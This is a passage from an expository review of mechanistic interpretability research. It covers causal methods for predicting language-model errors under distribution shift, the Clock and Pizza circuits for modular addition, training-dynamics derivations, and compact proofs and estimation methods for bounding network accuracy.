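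Their methods depend on interchange interventions. Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. To find it in the network, we need two inputs:

- The base is "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", where the answer is the first name.
- The source is "Alice and Tom … Alice gave a drink to", where the answer is the second name.

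We run the network on both, then copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable from the source run into the base run. If we have found the right part, the base run should now end with "John", its own second name, rather than "Tom", because the variable holds a position, not a name.

The variable may be spread over many activations, so a method called distributed alignment search learns where it is. If **r** is the list of activations at the chosen place, the intervention is

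**r**_new = **r**_base + P(**r**_source − **r**_base),

where P keeps only the part of a list that lies along a limited set of directions, called a subspace. Training adjusts P so that the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. For the indirect-object task, Huang and colleagues used a subspace of 256 dimensions at the second occurrence of the repeated name. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of sentences, all of which the network had answered correctly. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

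The subspace is thus fitted, though the test it has to pass is causal. High accuracy shows that the subspace can control the answer on familiar inputs.

### From swaps to predictions

Huang and colleagues propose two ways to use the subspace on a new input. Counterfactual simulation has four steps:

1. Run the network on the new input and record its activations in the subspace.
2. Copy them into runs on several familiar inputs that the network answered correctly.
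3. Use the algorithm to work out what each of those runs should now output.
4. Score the new input by how often, or how strongly, the runs give the expected output.

For example, if the network answered the new sentence with its second name, its answer to every familiar sentence should switch to that sentence's second name. If the results are mixed, the network probably hasn't computed a clear position for the new sentence, and its answer is more likely to be wrong. When the expected output is based on the network's own answer, the method can miss cases where the network computes a clear but wrong position and acts on it.

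Value probing avoids the extra runs. It trains a simple classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the subspace. On a new input, the score is the classifier's confidence in the value it picks. An ordinary correctness probe instead learns directly from examples of right and wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues tried these methods on five tasks:

- In the indirect-object task, the prompt asks for the name that is not repeated.
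- PriceTag asks whether a price lies within a given range.
- RAVEL asks which country a city is in.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, then asks which book a passage comes from.

They changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typing errors or rewording the question. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. The table gives AUROC for some of these changes. For the model's own confidence, it shows the best of four versions on each test, which favours that method.

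| Task and change | Model's confidence | Correctness probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL, new language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
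| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was more reliable than value probing. It did best on 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much larger on the indirect-object task and PriceTag, where researchers know the algorithm well, than on MMLU, where the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format.

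The PriceTag results show why performance on familiar inputs is a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones. The correctness probe's score fell from 0.96 with dollar signs to 0.63 with another currency sign, while counterfactual simulation's fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. One measure of the model's confidence also varied widely, scoring 0.93 when the Harry Potter passages were longer and 0.49 when the question was reworded.

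In another test with RAVEL, Huang and colleagues put two example cities from one country in the prompt and varied the country. The model's accuracy ranged from 89% with Vietnamese cities to 72% with cities in Suriname. The best score from the model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.74, but the score from counterfactual simulation with the answers matched to countries stayed between 0.92 and 0.95.

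### What the method takes for granted

These methods predict whether an answer is right, but they don't predict what a wrong answer will be or explain how the network arrived at it. The prediction has little practical use for the indirect-object task, because anyone can check the answer by reading the sentence. It is more useful for questions whose answers nobody has checked.

Huang and colleagues also assume that the task stays the same. They changed only details that the algorithm doesn't use, so a network using it should still succeed, whereas Nainani and colleagues changed something the algorithm depends on. If Mary and John both occur twice, no name is left unrepeated, so the prompt has no right answer for counterfactual simulation to predict. The 0.997 that counterfactual simulation scored with Chinese names is therefore no evidence that the three-step algorithm would hold for the sentences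 on which it failed in GPT-2.

The result also does not show that only causal features can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, since Kaufmann and colleagues predicted it in bracket networks by observing attention patterns. But the location of the features did matter in Huang and colleagues' tests. With Chinese names, an ordinary correctness probe scored 0.81 on activations from where the position variable had been found, and 0.61 on activations from the end of the prompt.

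### A replication with computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on a different problem. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each program was correct. The models were mediocre judges, so it would be useful to know which verdicts to trust. Campos and colleagues looked for a six-dimensional subspace that controls the verdict, trained the predictors on programs in one programming language, and tested them on programs in another.

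| AUROC for the verdict | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Correctness probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the result resembles Huang and colleagues', but the advantage is smaller. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average, and random subspaces of the same size did much worse, so the learned directions matter. Most of the benefit came from recognizing problems on which the model is an unreliable judge. Among programs for the same problem, the causal methods were no better than the ordinary probe at identifying wrong verdicts. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant advantage.

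The methods failed one test with a larger change in inputs. Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts about programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, then tested them on BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use existing software libraries. All the predictors scored slightly below 0.5, while the model's own confidence scored 0.55. When the researchers swapped the two datasets, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as the model's confidence.

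Huang and colleagues had found that subspaces with a higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions, except when the accuracy was already close to 1. This relationship did not hold in gpt-oss. In some later layers, more than 90% of swaps changed the verdict as intended, yet value probing predicted no better on new languages than it did with random directions. In two earlier layers, only 54 to 64% of swaps worked, but the predictions were better. This may be because a subspace close to the output holds little more than the "Yes" or "No" that the model is about to give, so swapping it would change the verdict every time, whether or not the verdict was right. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar layers in Qwen3-Coder, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 95%, still gave useful predictions.

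## Modular addition and proofs: accounts derived from the weights

The algorithm for the indirect-object task came from experiments on one kind of sentence and failed on another. In a much smaller network, researchers can read an algorithm from the weights and check it on every possible input. The best-known example is a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

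Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers as training data. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

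### Adding angles

The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which the network can do from the coordinates with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

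sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity compares the result with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.

For example, 7 + 8 modulo 11 is 4. On the circle with k = 1, the coordinates of 7 are (−0.655, −0.756) and those of 8 are (−0.142, −0.990). The first two identities combine them into (−0.655, 0.756), which is the position of 4. But 3 and 5 are close to 4 on this circle and score 0.84, so a small error could change the answer. Adding the scores from other frequencies widens the gap between 4 and these neighbours.

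| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.65 | 0.60 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.42 | −0.65 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| 1 or 7 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 0.84 | −0.26 |
| 0 or 8 | −0.65 | −0.14 | −0.96 | −1.76 |
| 9 or 10 | −0.96 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

As in Fresnel's sum, the waves reinforce each other in one place and largely cancel elsewhere. With 113 numbers, the right answer is harder to distinguish from the nearest wrong ones, which would score 0.998 on the first circle. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

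### Checking the weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues split the network's weights into sine and cosine waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are strong in the weights that encode the input numbers, and later parts of the network use five of these. The weights that turn the MLP's activations into logits consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of the weights' size.

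These weights project the MLP's activations onto ten directions. In each direction, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains between 93% and 98% of the variation. The complete formula expresses each logit as a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. With five fitted coefficients, it explains 95% of the variation in 1.4 million logits.

The ablations agree with this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the account performs better than the network and does not describe it exactly. The GPT-2 circuit that made too few mistakes was inexact in the same way. But the loss was already tiny here, so the discrepancy hardly affects the answers.

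The five weights and the choice of frequencies are specific to this network, but the identities hold for all numbers. These identities explain why the network gives correct answers for pairs that were not in its training data. A table of memorized answers would have matched the training pairs equally well, but it would have given no reason to expect correct answers on other pairs.

Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network would do at each stage of training if it used only the five frequencies. This score began to improve before the network's performance on unseen pairs did. However, it could not have given early warning of the change, because calculating it required knowing which frequencies the finished network would use.

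### A different procedure in similar networks

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes similar networks trained to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had to weight every position equally. The second group also placed numbers on circles, but seemed to average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a clock face, the point midway between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1. Doubling that angle gives 2, which is 11 + 3 modulo 12. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because midpoints with the same answer fall in the same slices of the disc. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock.

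The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are, since

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the sines have the same first factor. A circle's contribution to the logit for c is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

while the Clock has only the second factor. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and the direction is lost. On a clock face this happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, although the answers differ. Other circles can compensate. For 1 + 6 modulo 11, the extra factor is only 0.14 when k is 1, but 0.96 when k is 2 and 0.84 when k is 4.

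In a network without ordinary attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75%. When Zhong and colleagues left this network with only one circle, it answered 33% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. The accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference in this way. Many networks used neither method. Among transformers that answered every validation pair correctly, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers.

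An account can therefore hold for every input to one network and still be wrong about another network trained for the same task. Nanda and colleagues' tests on unseen pairs are evidence of generalization across inputs, but not that the next network will use the same algorithm. Accuracy can't show which algorithm a network uses, because Clock and Pizza networks can both be perfectly accurate. The bracket-checking networks could be told apart by their behaviour on new strings, but someone who retrains a modular addition network has to examine the new weights to identify its algorithm.

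Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute how different the two procedures are. They model each first-layer neuron, before its threshold, as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are fixed angles. They prove that if the two angles are equal in every neuron, the activations for one frequency form the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses. In hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention formed this disc almost as consistently as those without it. So did the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm.

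That conclusion depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. A description of the first layer may well carry over from one network to the other, but it does not explain why only one of them fails on certain pairs when reduced to a single circle. The labels "Clock" and "Pizza" are also approximate. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that Pizza networks also use waves at twice their main frequencies, which compensate for the weakness on opposite numbers and bring the logits closer to the Clock's.

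### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input, which does not explain how it does so. Yip and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. Each neuron has its own angle φ. It computes cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), apart from a factor that is the same for all neurons of that frequency, and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. It then adds the result to the logit for c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ). If the angles are evenly spread, the sum over many neurons is close to an integral:

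∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Each neuron supplies one of the thin rectangles that together approximate the area under a curve. For one frequency in the main network, neighbouring angles were about 3° apart on average. The widths of the rectangles and the steepest slope of the curve limit the error, so Yip and colleagues could bound it without running the MLP on every pair of inputs. The error from the omitted term in Bernoulli's pendulum formula can also be bounded without testing every case.

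### Deriving the algorithm from training

Yip and colleagues found the doubled angle, 2φ, by inspecting a finished network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the equations that describe how training changes the weights. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the largest initial size and the best-aligned angles grows much faster than the others and eventually dominates the neuron. The neuron's output angle also approaches twice its input angle.

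In experiments with 512 neurons and addition modulo 23, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. The angles of the neurons at each frequency were almost evenly spread, which makes the unwanted terms cancel. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a related task in which each number is represented by a shifted copy of a pattern made from several waves, and predicts that a network learns the strongest waves first.

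These derivations also explain some of the variation between networks, because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. They are the closest counterpart in this field to deriving Fresnel's factors from the wave equation, but they apply only in a narrow regime. He and colleagues analyse two-layer networks with small initial weights, and most of their proofs replace ReLU with squaring. Their main experiments trained on every pair, so those runs could not test generalization to unseen pairs, which they study separately.

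### A guaranteed minimum accuracy

If researchers understand a network's weights, they should be able to prove something about its behaviour without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right on an average of 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

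Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to. For the input 10, 20, 22, 23, it gives about 76% of its attention to 23 and 22% to 22, so 23 normally gets the highest logit.

The simplest proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the network is right whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on mixtures of these inputs. For example, the input 5, 9, 40, 12 needs no separate check if the network is right on all the relevant inputs that contain 40, a final 12 and only one of 5 and 9.

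Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace whatever it leaves out with worst-case values. Mean ablation, which researchers used to test the GPT-2 circuit, substitutes typical values and so gives no guarantee. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, and its last column is roughly the number of quantities that the explanation does not determine.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained quantities |
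|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also use a cheaper approximation for attention | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The guarantees get weaker although the networks stay the same. With a bound of 31.6%, the proof could not rule out errors on the other inputs, but the network may still be correct on them. The bounds were generally tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation, so a proof can also measure how good an explanation is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine operations such as permutations. Its own, more complete explanation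 gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

### How small errors spoil a proof

The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices (tables of weights). One pattern in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so Gross and colleagues could keep only that pattern and lose little. To save more work, they tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. The leftover errors were small, but the proof had to allow for the worst way they could combine. The bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became worthless.

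Suppose a logit is the sum of 100 terms, each wrong by 0.01 in an unknown direction. If the directions are random, the total error is typically about 0.1. If they all agree, it is 1. A correct answer that leads by 0.5 is almost certainly safe if the directions are random, but a proof that assumes the worst case cannot certify it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel. Real networks may depend on this cancellation without a simple structure that guarantees it.

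### Proofs compared with random tests

Testing a random sample is a much easier way to estimate average accuracy than proving a bound on it. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 random inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that it is right on more than 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way. Even the second proof in the table guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%.

A sample is less useful for finding rare mistakes. At 99.92% accuracy, the network is wrong on about 13,000 inputs, but a test of 1,000 random inputs would have a 45% chance of missing all of them. If users later sent mostly those inputs, the network's accuracy would fall far below the earlier score. The proof based on three different numbers identifies particular inputs on which the network must be right, however often they occur. Gross and colleagues' method can therefore give a new bound when the mix of inputs changes.

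Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are looking for a compromise between proof and sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate from the weights how the averages, spreads and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. They assume that the omitted terms are small, as is typical in wide random networks, instead of assuming the worst case.

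For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. It did especially well on rare events. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, and that many samples would almost always miss such an event. At eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The estimates also have no guarantee for any particular network, and the networks tested had random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that applying the method to trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights.

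### What blocks larger networks

Large language models also seem to use circles for arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that three of them represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line. It changes the activations to test which layers build and read the helix for a + b, and attributes the addition to the Clock algorithm. But the Pizza algorithm also ends with the angle for a + b, so a helix for the answer does not by itself show how the model reached it. The paper leaves open how particular components carry out the steps.

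Proofs are harder to extend. Gross and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to build them automatically, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the bound after the next is

Kε + e,

where e is the new error and K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer could double a difference, an error in the first of ten layers might be 512 times as large by the last. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

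In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) limit their guarantees to one layer and slight variations of one sentence. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the network when synonyms replace words. When they retrained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 to reduce this bound, it fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the sentences in which a synonym replaced a single word. The verification software cannot yet track a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to estimate the range of activations reaching each layer.

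Language models also produce long sequences of tokens, and Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain only one token at a time. Proofs and derivations from training both need an exact description of the task. Addition modulo 113 has one, because all its inputs can be listed and each has one right answer, but nobody has a comparable description of the text a language model may receive, or a formal definition of a good reply.
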